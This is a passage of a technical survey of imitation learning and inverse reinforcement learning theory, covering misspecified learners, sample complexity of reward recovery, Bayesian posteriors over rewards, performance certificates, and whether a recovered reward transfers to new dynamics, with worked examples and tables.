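Resetting the learner to the expert's states makes most sense if the learner can do what the expert does. A humanoid robot gains little from practising basketball dunks from just below the rim if it cannot jump that high. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues study learners whose policy class does not contain the expert's policy in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025).

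Espinosa-Dice and colleagues begin with a negative result, adapted from earlier work on reinforcement learning. For some classes of up to 2ᵀ policies on tasks of T steps, any algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the class to get within 1/4 of the best policy. The queries may go to a simulator or to an expert who reveals the long-term value of any action. Since IRL has less information, no IRL algorithm can be efficient for every such class. The difficulty is in computation and interaction, because they also describe a method that needs few demonstrations. But that method has to know the dynamics and compare every pair of policies, which is impractical for neural networks.

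An efficient algorithm therefore needs some further assumption. Theirs is reward-agnostic policy completeness, which limits the following quantity:

ε_Π = max over π and r of { E[ maxₐ Advπ(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ Advπ(s, a) with a drawn from π′ ] }

Both averages are over the expert's states, and the advantages use the candidate reward r. The first term is the most that one better action per state could add to the current policy π. The second is the most that a policy in the learner's class could add. If the difference is small for every policy and reward in the two classes, the learner can improve nearly as much as an unrestricted agent.

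This can hold even if the learner does not copy the expert's actions. Suppose a robot cannot use the door between the two rooms but can get through a hatch beside it. It will never match the expert in A, but ε_Π is still zero if all candidate rewards depend only on the room. ε_Π is nonzero if some candidate rewards depend on using the door.

Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between training a reward to separate the learner from the expert and improving the policy from chosen reset states, starting with the last step and working backwards. With unlimited expert data and n rounds, its gap is at most

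Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(log|R| / n)

where ε is the error of each policy improvement and |R| now stands for the number of candidate rewards. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues count the condition as satisfied if ε_Π does not grow with T, which makes the first term linear. That is a weak requirement. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than T, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1. For a very restricted class ε_Π can be as large as T, as Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, an earlier draft, point out, and the quadratic term then returns.

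The theory also suggests resetting to states that the best policy in the learner's class would visit, even if these come from a worse demonstrator. The experiments tested this with a four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the expert's route and the robot had to find an entirely different one. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze, while FILTER kept training the robot in places it could not reach. In a second set of tasks, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, so it could not be reset to the expert's states. GUITAR learned faster there than IRL with ordinary starts, and cloning did poorly throughout.

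These comparisons favoured GUITAR, because its reset states came from the best policy available to the learner, which nobody would have in a real application. An appendix considers worse data. The analysis also does not consider whether any policy can recover from a mistake. At the edge of a cliff none can, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition does not account for this. They leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure of difficulty for a learner that cannot do what the expert does.

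## How many demonstrations it takes to recover a reward

How much data IRL needs depends on whether the goal is to recover a policy with a small performance gap, the whole feasible reward set, or the parameters of one particular reward. In the two-room example, an estimate that doubles the reward for B still gives a perfect policy, but its weight is off by 1 and it is only one of the infinitely many feasible rewards.

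Abbeel and Ng's formula, which gives about 1,750 demonstrations for the two rooms, and Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning both concern the policy. Recovering a reward requires different measures of error and different sample sizes.

### Learning every feasible reward

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error in an estimated feasible set by its Hausdorff distance from the true set. This distance is at most ε if every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set is within ε of some reward in the true set. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference in any entry. All rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step.

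The setting favours the learner, which can query any state, action and time step and receive a sample of the next state and of the expert's action. The learner only needs to know which actions the expert ever takes, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. If the expert is deterministic, one query per state and time step is enough to find this out. The main analysis therefore treats the expert's policy as known, and its bounds count queries about the transition probabilities.

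With S states, K actions and a horizon of T steps, Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm with accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an average of at least

(1/1024) × T³SK/ε² × [ ½ log(1/δ) + S/5 ]

queries. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, T² replaces T³. The term with log(1/δ) comes from a state where every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one unknown action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The expert does not take this action, so a feasible reward that favours the good state must compensate for it, and the learner has to find the action to know which entry to adjust.

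The term with S comes from tasks where each action makes some next states slightly more likely and others less so. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with S, and a feasible reward may depend on any of them. A learner needs only the average value of the next state, one number per action, when the reward is fixed, but it needs the whole next-state distribution to cover all feasible rewards at once.

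A simple algorithm achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. It samples every combination of state, action and step once per round and stops when its confidence bounds fall below ε. But the constants differ greatly. With 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and 97 per cent confidence, the lower bound is about 12,600 queries, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 3.6 billion.

Restricting which rewards are allowed can make it harder to estimate the set of rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. Suppose one door leads to room B 51 per cent of the time and to room A otherwise, another leads to either room with equal probability, and the expert picks the first. If the reward depends only on the room, B must be worth at least as much as A. A learner that estimates 49 per cent instead of 51 concludes that A must be worth at least as much as B. The true reward may be −1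 in A and 1 in B, in which case the nearest reward in the estimated set is zero in both rooms, at a distance of 1. Moving the true and estimated percentages closer to 50 from either side does not shrink this distance. If rewards may also depend on the action, adding a tiny bonus for choosing the expert's door is enough to bring the true reward into the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps in the estimated set when they require the same reward at every step or a minimum margin between actions.

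If the estimated set is accurate, planning with any reward in it produces a policy that is nearly optimal for some truly feasible reward, with a loss of order Tε. But the expert's own reward may be a different feasible reward.

### Learning from fixed records

Many learners cannot choose which states to query and have only a fixed collection of runs. In this offline setting, the runs may come from the expert or from someone else, and the expert's action is recorded in each state. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gives an algorithm for this setting.

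Zhao and colleagues start from the recipe for producing feasible rewards, in which one picks any state values V and any penalties for the actions the expert avoids. The learner estimates the rule that turns these choices into a reward. To measure the error, they fix an evaluation policy, compare its value under the true and estimated rewards for the same choices, and take the largest difference over all choices, so errors count only in states that the policy visits. They prove that comparing rewards produced by the same choices is at least as strict as using the Hausdorff distance, provided both use the same measure of error between individual rewards.

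The number of runs needed depends on a concentrability coefficient, which is roughly the largest ratio between how often the evaluation policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data include it. If the evaluation policy spends half its time in A, but A makes up only 1 per cent of the data, the ratio for A is 50. If every recorded run starts in B and stays there, the ratio is infinite for any policy that enters A, and the guarantee does not cover that policy however many more runs of the same kind are collected.

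The algorithm handles poorly covered actions with pessimism, lowering each estimated reward by an allowance for uncertainty so that, with high probability, the estimate r̂ never exceeds the true feasible reward r. To see why this helps, let π be a good policy whose values under r and r̂ differ by at most ε, and let π̂ be the best policy for r̂.

1. The value of π̂ under r is at least its value under r̂, because r̂ is never too high.
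2. The value of π̂ under r̂ is at least that of π, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂.
3. The value of π under r̂ is at most ε below its value under r.

So π̂ is at most ε worse than π under the true reward. This bound requires accurate values only for π, whereas an estimate that was sometimes too high could lead the planner to states the data do not cover. However, because the estimates are lowered to reflect gaps in the data, a low reward for leaving B does not show that the expert dislikes leaving.

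The number of runs needed and the computing time both grow polynomially with the size of the task and the coefficient, and lower bounds show that the sample sizes are close to the smallest possible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is in this sense not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their online algorithm, which can explore and query the expert, gives a guarantee for all evaluation policies at once. Both results are for tasks with a finite table of states.

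### Why large state spaces need a different target

A table is impractical when the states are camera images, so theorists often turn to linear MDPs, where the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this makes the amount of data needed depend on d and not on the number of states, S. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set must still grow at least in proportion to S, even with a deterministic expert and free choice of which states to query.

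The obstacle is the expert's policy, which may not have a simple form even when the environment does. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner who knows the complete policy can estimate the feasible set from a number of exploratory runs that does not depend on the number of states, S. Without the complete policy, the learner might miss an expert action in an unqueried state that would rule out some of the rewards.

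They therefore replace the set with a score for each candidate reward, the expert's shortfall under it:

C(r) = J⋆(r) − Jᴱ(r)

Here J⋆(r) is the best achievable return under r and Jᴱ(r) is the expert's return. Feasible rewards score zero. IRL then becomes a classification problem in which the learner accepts a reward if its score is below a chosen threshold. In a small example from the paper, the expert slightly prefers a muffin to a cake and hates the soup. The last column adds what the expert would lose, under the true reward, if a planner used the candidate reward to order food.

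| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score C(r) | True loss from planning with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Soup far ahead | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Soup slightly ahead of muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

The feasible set excludes all three wrong rewards without distinguishing between them, while the score separates a slightly wrong reward from one that reverses the expert's preferences. But the last row scores as well as the second, because the expert only ever eats the muffin and so gives no information about the soup. A low score shows that the expert does well under the reward, but not that a planner using the reward will serve the expert well.

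To estimate the score, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without reference to any reward. For each candidate, it then estimates J⋆ by planning with the exploration data and Jᴱ by averaging the features in the demonstrations. In a linear MDP, up to constants and logarithms, it estimates the scores of all linear rewards to within ε from

T³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory runs.

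Neither number depends on S. If the threshold is ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and no reward it accepts has a true score above 2ε. In tabular tasks, the number of exploratory runs is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati and colleagues ran no experiments and acknowledge that real tasks seldom satisfy the assumptions of a linear MDP.

### Estimating the weights of one reward

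Asking for one reward's parameters makes sense only if something fixes the scale and the shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume a known temperature α, known dynamics and a reward θ · φ that is linear in d known, bounded features. They also assume that every change in the weights θ changes the soft-optimal behaviour. The learner solves the min-max problem over weights of limited length. Let θ⋆ be the weights it would choose with unlimited data and θ̂ the weights it chooses from n demonstrations. The measure of error is

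(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ⋆)

where M, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ⋆, gives the most weight to errors that affect behaviour.

Their theorem states that once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times

D log(1/δ)/n + B² log²(1/δ)/(λn²)

B bounds the length of a run's total feature vector, and λ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. D, the effective dimension, compares how much feature totals vary across the expert's runs with the curvature M. The same expression divided by α bounds the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's. This excess is measured from the best reward in the class, so the expert need not be soft-optimal.

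If the expert is soft-optimal for a reward in the class, and the starting state and transitions are deterministic, D equals αd, so the average excess divergence is d/(2n) to leading order. With 10 features and 500 demonstrations, this is 10/(2 × 500) = 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, at a divergence of 0.01 the probability of any event differs between expert and learner by at most about 7 percentage points, so the performance gap is at most about 7 per cent of the range of possible returns.

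Earlier IRL bounds on the same excess loss shrank as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations, rather than the twice as many needed at a rate of 1/n. The improvement does not automatically carry over to the performance gap, because Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, which turns 1/n back into 1/√n.

The proof relies on the demonstrations entering the loss only through their average feature totals. If that average is off by a vector e, the learner minimises the true loss minus θ · e, so its excess true loss is at most (θ̂ − θ⋆) · e. Because the loss curves upwards around θ⋆, a small e moves the minimum only a short way, and θ̂ − θ⋆ is proportional to e. The excess loss is then proportional to the square of e, which shrinks as 1/n because e is the error in an average. A cruder analysis would bound θ̂ − θ⋆ by a constant and get 1/√n.

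This reasoning fails if the curvature can vanish very close to θ⋆. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out by showing that the loss's third derivatives are never large relative to its second derivatives, a property called pseudo-self-concordance.

The number of demonstrations needed, n, depends on how often the expert errs. Suppose runs in the two rooms start in A and last 11 steps without discounting, α is 1, and each step in B gives a reward of θ. The log-odds of heading for B are then θ at each of the ten steps where the choice matters. If θ is 1, the expert errs 27 per cent of the time, and 100 demonstrations typically give θ to within about 0.07. If θ is 9, the expert errs once in 8,100 choices, and 100 demonstrations will probably contain no mistakes. If they contain none, the estimate rises to whatever limit the designer has set. The learner still predicts the expert well, because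 any large θ implies nearly the same behaviour. But the curvature is about 1,600 times smaller than when θ is 1, and the number of demonstrations the theorem requires is larger by the same factor. Another version of the theorem drops this requirement but has larger constants.

Randomness in the environment raises D. If half of the runs start in each room, the min-max learner again fails to separate the effect of the random start from the expert's choices, and D rises from 1 to 1.13 for the expert with θ = 1 and to about 204 for the expert with θ = 9. Maximum likelihood avoids this increase because its effective dimension remains d for a soft-optimal expert. But its objective may not be convex, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate under random transitions.

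There is also a lower bound of the same order. Even if the learner already knows the expert's weights to within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood, for large enough n every estimator has a squared error of at least cαd/n, with probability at least one half, for some weights in that neighbourhood. The proof places at least 8ᵈ weight vectors close together and shows that n demonstrations contain too little information to tell which one produced them. In the deterministic case, the upper and lower bounds therefore depend on d and n in the same way. The constant c in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the lower bound doesn't help a project decide how many demonstrations to collect.

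Behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation. IRL therefore needs fewer demonstrations than cloning when the expert's reward is simpler than its policy, and more when the policy is simpler.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

When demonstrations are scarce, it can help to use the wrong discount factor. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's γ₀, and use it both to infer the reward and to plan. Write h = 1/(1 − γ̂) and h₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀) for the effective numbers of steps that learner and expert look ahead. With N recorded state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and R_max, their bound on the loss from any starting state is

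R_max × { 2h² √[ log(S|Π|/(2δ)) / (2N) ] + (h₀ − h) }

where |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward at γ̂. Looking further ahead increases the first term, which reflects overfitting to limited data, and reduces the second, which is the cost of short-sightedness. The best h may therefore lie below h₀.

The bound is more useful for how it changes with the planning horizon and the amount of data than for its numerical value. With γ₀ = 0.99, h₀ is 100 and no policy can lose more than 100R_max, yet the bound for a learner that looks 10 steps ahead is at least 90R_max, however much data it has. The proof also shows only that some reward consistent with the estimated policy is close to the true one, and an algorithm may return a different consistent reward.

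Xu and colleagues also argue that |Π| grows with the discount factor, starting from a single policy at γ̂ = 0. Their argument holds only if all candidate rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state. In the two-room example, a reward that gives 1 point for each action a chosen policy takes and 0 for any other action makes that policy optimal at any discount factor, so |Π| is always 4. Even without this argument, the factor h² produces a trade-off.

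The experiments are better evidence that a shorter horizon helps. Xu and colleagues tested Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL on four kinds of grid task, with ten random environments of each kind and a true discount factor of 0.99. Two kinds had a few rewarded goals on grids of 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 cells. In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, either linearly or non-linearly. For each of 20 discount factors, the learner trained on 80 per cent of the expert's data. It then kept the factor that best predicted the rest.

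With little data, raising the discount factor first reduced the number of states where the learner's action differed from the expert's, then increased it sharply. The best factor was below 0.99 for both algorithms at every amount of data. Cross-validation chose factors almost as good as those chosen using the expert's action in every state, and the resulting policies made clearly fewer errors than policies learned with the true factor. The comparison with the true factor matters because the search covered only factors below 0.99 and so could not have selected it.

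As the data increased, the best discount factor first fell and then rose. The bound predicts only the rise, because more data always reduces the error added by looking further ahead. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps by extending the expert's choices to nearby states that the data do not cover. With plenty of data, the linear program did well even at very low discount factors, where it only reproduces the expert's action in each state, as behavioural cloning does. Maximum entropy IRL did not do well at those discount factors, because its reward was linear in a limited set of features and could not reproduce every action.

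All these results report the number of states with a wrong action, not the amount of return lost. A shorter horizon might reduce the number of wrong actions but leave the ones that lose the most return, particularly in tasks where the reward is many steps away.

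## Choosing and certifying a policy when many rewards fit

However many demonstrations a learner has, many rewards may still fit them, and the learner has to choose a policy anyway. Let the loss of a policy under a reward be the best return achievable under that reward minus the policy's return. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of choosing into three groups:

- A best-case rule picks any reward that fits and plans with it.
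- A worst-case rule picks the policy whose largest loss, over all the rewards that fit, is as small as possible.
- An average-case rule gives each reward a weight and picks the policy with the smallest weighted average loss.

Suppose the two-room expert always starts in B and stays there, while the learner starts in A. The learner is given three of the four rewards, but only a range, −1 to 1, for the fourth, the reward x for staying in A. Every x in this range fits the expert's behaviour, because leaving B to collect x never earns more than staying there. From A, leaving at once earns 9 and staying forever earns 10x. The last column weights all values of x equally.

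| Learner's policy from A | Loss if x = 1 | Loss if x = −1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | 0 | 19 | 9.025 |
| Leave at once | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Stay forever in one run out of 20, otherwise leave at once | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 |

A best-case planner that happens to pick x = 1 may stay in A and lose 19. Lazzati and Metelli class maximum entropy IRL and guided cost learning as best-case methods. The worst-case rule, which they had proposed earlier in 2025, picks the last row. It cuts the largest possible loss from 1 to 0.95 but makes the average loss 19 times as large. It is also hard to compute in general, and in some tasks every policy's largest loss is infinite unless the designer caps the rewards. The average-case rule leaves at once under these weights, but it would stay in A if nearly all the weight were on values close to 1.

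### Averaging over a posterior

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating the weights as probabilities. The designer starts with a prior P(r), a distribution over rewards that represents what is known before seeing any demonstrations. Assuming a Boltzmann expert, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into a posterior:

P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) × Π exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆(s, b)/α)

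The product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs, the sum runs over all actions b, and Q⋆ is computed under r. A designer who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior. A Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits tasks where most states carry little reward. If the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the most probable reward under the Laplace prior is the one Ng and Russell's method returns.

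Suppose A gives no reward and B gives −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability one third. At α = 1, an expert chooses the action leading to B with probability 0.29, 0.50 or 0.71 respectively. If the expert chooses that action five times in a row, the posterior probabilities of the three rewards are 0.9, 14.5 and 84.5 per cent, and the average reward for B is 0.84.

With more states there are too many rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through them:

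1. Start at a random point on a grid of possible rewards and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
3. If the current policy is not optimal for that reward, find one that is, starting from the current policy.
4. Move to the new reward with probability min(1, its posterior probability divided by the old one's), and return to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, so it doesn't need the posterior's normalising constant. Step 3 usually takes little computation because neighbouring rewards tend to have similar optimal policies.

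Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges in a number of steps roughly proportional to the square of the number of states, if the largest allowed reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. This condition changes the inference, because at a fixed temperature smaller rewards make the expert's choices look more random. Ramachandran and Amir consider it harmless because rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. The repeated planning still takes a lot of computation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent attempt to extend Bayesian IRL to higher-dimensional tasks.

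Planning with the posterior mean reward minimises the average loss, which is the average of the best achievable returns minus the average return of the chosen policy. The choice of policy does not affect the best achievable returns. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under their average. In the example with unknown x, the mean of x is 0, and a planner that uses this value leaves A. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the argument also works for new dynamics.

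Ramachandran and Amir state the result for every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but their argument supports it only for the sum or a weighted average. Minimising the largest loss over starting states can require a different policy, because it then matters whether large losses in different states occur under the same reward.

Supervised learning is an alternative to sampling for finding the best reward for imitation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves that an ideal supervised learner converges to this reward with unlimited data, given enough model capacity and coverage of the task.

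Choi and Kim objected in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left. One action usually moves right, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses to move right. With a uniform prior on the two end rewards, a planner using the posterior mean returns to the left end from the first two states, while a planner using the most probable reward chooses the expert's action in every state. In gridworlds, the most probable reward gave a smaller loss than the sampled mean in seven of eight comparisons with the same prior.

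These results are consistent with the argument for the mean, which concerns the average over experts who follow the assumed model. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so it gives some probability to rewards under which the chain expert's choices were wrong. When the expert makes no mistakes, those rewards shift the mean in the wrong direction.

### A prior that favours some policies

Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over a box, where every reward lies between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others, although it looks neutral. In their example, adapted to the two rooms, nobody can leave B and both actions there have the same effect. With a discount factor close to 1, staying in A is best only if its reward exceeds both of the rewards available in B, which happens for one third of the box. Each of the two policies that stay in A is therefore optimal for a sixth of the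 box, and each of the two that leave is optimal for a third. Someone who uses this prior assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that experts who leave A are twice as common as those who stay.

Their alternative prior spreads probability evenly over values and advantages instead of rewards. By the recipe for feasible rewards, every reward is the sum of a part set by its optimal values V and a part set by its advantages. The new prior draws each V(s) uniformly from a range centred on zero, and the advantage of each non-optimal action uniformly from between −C and 0. Adjusting the range of V for each policy makes all deterministic policies equally likely.

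This prior also makes the average reward easy to calculate. The values average to zero, leaving only the advantage, which is 0 for the expert's action and averages −C/2 for the others. After rescaling, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. In a state the expert never visits, each of the K actions is equally likely to be the best, so each has an average reward of 1/K. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the average is log π(a | s), which is the no-foresight reward again.

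If the two-room expert is only seen staying in B, the average reward is 1 for staying there, 0 for leaving and 1/2 for either action in A. In A, the expected return is then 9.5 for leaving and 5 for staying, so the learner leaves. If half of all runs start in A, Lazzati and Metelli's bound requires eight demonstrations to recover the average reward exactly with 95 per cent confidence. The bound depends on the probability that a run visits the expert's least-visited state.

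The result is close to plain imitation. In a 10 by 10 gridworld whose direction arrows had been reversed, the learned policy tried to replay the expert's actions. A learner that had seen the expert in both rooms would therefore fail in the rewired two-room building, just as the clone does. Lazzati and Metelli use their prior to treat policies equally when nothing else is known, without claiming that real experts' rewards follow it. This equal treatment may not hold in a new environment.

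### A high-confidence bound on the loss

A low average loss can hide a small chance of a very large one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bound a high quantile of the loss, known in finance as the value at risk. Their method works for any policy, however it was obtained:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute feature weights sum to 1.
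2. Compute the policy's loss under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − 1/2, rounded up.

Here q is the quantile, and z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the method reports the 961st loss instead of the 950th, to allow for sampling error. The formula treats the samples as independent, although each point on a random walk depends on the one before it.

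Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random gridworlds with eight terrain types, using the policy from Abbeel and Ng's projection method. The table compares the bound with one derived from Syed and Schapire's theorem.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 99 per cent quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
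| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 |

The older bound is uninformative in these gridworlds because it is at least 10, and no policy can lose more than that. Reducing it to 0.94 would take 23,146 demonstrations. The true loss was below the 95 per cent quantile bound in 98 per cent of cases.

A driving simulator experiment used the bound to rank three policies after one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. The last column gives the alternative to the bound, which is the largest difference between the policy's total and the demonstration's total for any single feature.

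| Policy | Collisions | 95 per cent quantile bound | Feature-difference bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, aims for other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-difference bound ranks the safe driver last because its lane use differs most from the demonstrator's. The posterior takes into account that the demonstrator avoided every possible collision.

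The certificate assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that the prior is reasonable and that the Boltzmann model has the right temperature. The bound often fell below the true loss when the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time but the learner's likelihood assumed near-perfect choices. The gridworld tests favoured the method by drawing the true rewards at random from the range covered by the uniform prior. If an expert had unusual preferences, the policy's loss could be far greater than the bound.

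A quantile also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. In the three-value example, going to B has a 0.9 per cent chance of losing 9, yet its 99 per cent quantile is 0. Brown and Niekum suggest conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, as one alternative. For the worst 1 per cent here, it is about 8.5.

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask for more demonstrations. A later rule by Brown and colleagues requests one from the starting state with the highest value at risk. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that the uncertain choice may come much later in the run, so asking directly about the state where it occurs would be more informative. Their method looks for the query that should reveal most about where the current policy makes serious mistakes. It aims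 for a policy whose loss is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

The expected number of queries has a proven upper bound, the first for noisy experts, but it is very loose. For the two rooms at α = 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 310,000 queries. In 10 by 10 gridworlds with two starting states, one version, which gives more weight to states that the policy visits often, reached zero loss within 50 queries. The unweighted version, which the bound covers, did about as well as the value-at-risk rule.

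### Certificates for new environments

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, certify how well a policy will do in environments it has not seen, such as a kitchen with different mugs. They assume the designer can score each run with a known cost between 0 and 1, so they do not have to infer a reward and the ambiguity of IRL does not arise.

Their training has two stages. A neural network first clones varied demonstrations, using a random input z to select among different ways of doing the task. The distribution of z therefore defines a distribution P₀ over policies. The second stage adjusts it to a new distribution P by trial runs in N fresh environments. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those environments,

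average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Results of this form are called PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds. Good demonstrations help by letting P stay close to P₀. For N = 500 and δ = 0.01, the square root is at least 0.09 even if P equals P₀, so the final certificates use a slightly tighter version of the inequality.

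| Task | N | Success after cloning | Guaranteed success | Success in simulated tests | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% | Not tested |

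The guarantee requires the new environments to come from the same distribution as the N training environments, though the demonstrations may come from another. A policy trained in simulation and run on a real robot does not meet this requirement. In the easy pushing task, two of the three real-robot trials fell below the guaranteed rate. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics were responsible, although with 15 boxes per trial, chance could also explain the shortfall. Even when the requirement is met, the guarantee covers only the average success rate, so a robot that succeeds with 93 per cent of mugs might fail every time with one particular shape.

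Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-DP*, use a PAC-Bayes bound to train diffusion policies, which generate a robot's actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The bound covers the error in predicting that noise, not success at the task. They multiply its divergence term by a factor between a ten-thousandth and a millionth, so the quantity they minimise is no longer a valid bound even on that error. The method can still work well for training, and success on a difficult tool-hanging task rose from 40 to 74 per cent. On two other tasks, the prediction error fell by more than half, but success also fell, from 92 to 90 per cent and from 76 to 70. After a wider search over settings, the method came out slightly ahead on both.

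*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly certifies the task performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning. It calculates a lower bound on performance in each sampled task, then accounts for having sampled only some of the possible tasks. If a policy succeeds in 20 runs out of 20, the standard Clopper–Pearson bound puts its success rate in that task above 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation would work for a policy learned from demonstrations, if someone can tell which runs succeeded.

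## Using a recovered reward in a new environment

Ren and colleagues' certificate for grasping mugs does not cover a robot whose motors have changed. IRL researchers have traditionally hoped that a recovered reward will still be useful in such a case, even though a copied policy is not. Its usefulness depends partly on how the learner represents the reward.

Suppose someone swaps the buttons in room A, so that "go" keeps the agent there and "stay" takes it to B, but leaves the buttons in B alone. The clone presses "go" in A for ever and earns 0, although 9 is available. A planner that uses the shaped reward computed earlier does the same, because that reward gives 0 for "go" in A and −0.9 for "stay", which makes pressing "go" for ever the best plan under it. Lazzati and Metelli's average reward leads to the same mistake. But with any reward that depends only on the room and is higher in B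 than in A, the planner goes to B, whether the values for A and B are 0 and 1 or −50 and 3.

The failure comes from storing one number per button, because each number depends on where the button used to lead. Shaping itself is harmless. If the planner recalculated the term γΦ(next room) − Φ(room) for the new buttons, the agent would get −0.9 for staying in A and 0 for moving to B, so it would leave.

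### Rewards that depend only on the state

The simplest version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) has this problem because it learns the advantage of each action in the training environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls this an entangled reward and proposes making the reward depend only on the state.

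"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that a learned reward that depends only on the state has the same optimal policy as the true reward under any dynamics, provided three conditions hold. The true reward must also depend only on the state. The learned reward must reproduce the expert's soft-optimal policy in the training environment. The training dynamics must be "decomposable", which means that the values of f(s) + g(s′) for every possible transition determine f and g up to a constant.

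Decomposability matters because some state rewards have no effect on behaviour in the original environment. For example, a knight in chess always moves to a square of the other colour. It would receive a bonus for white squares every other step whatever it did, so no one could tell from an expert's moves whether the reward included that bonus. If a new environment let the knight stand still, the bonus would affect the best choice of moves. Fu and colleagues note that the condition is satisfied if the agent can stay put in every state and can get from any state to any other.

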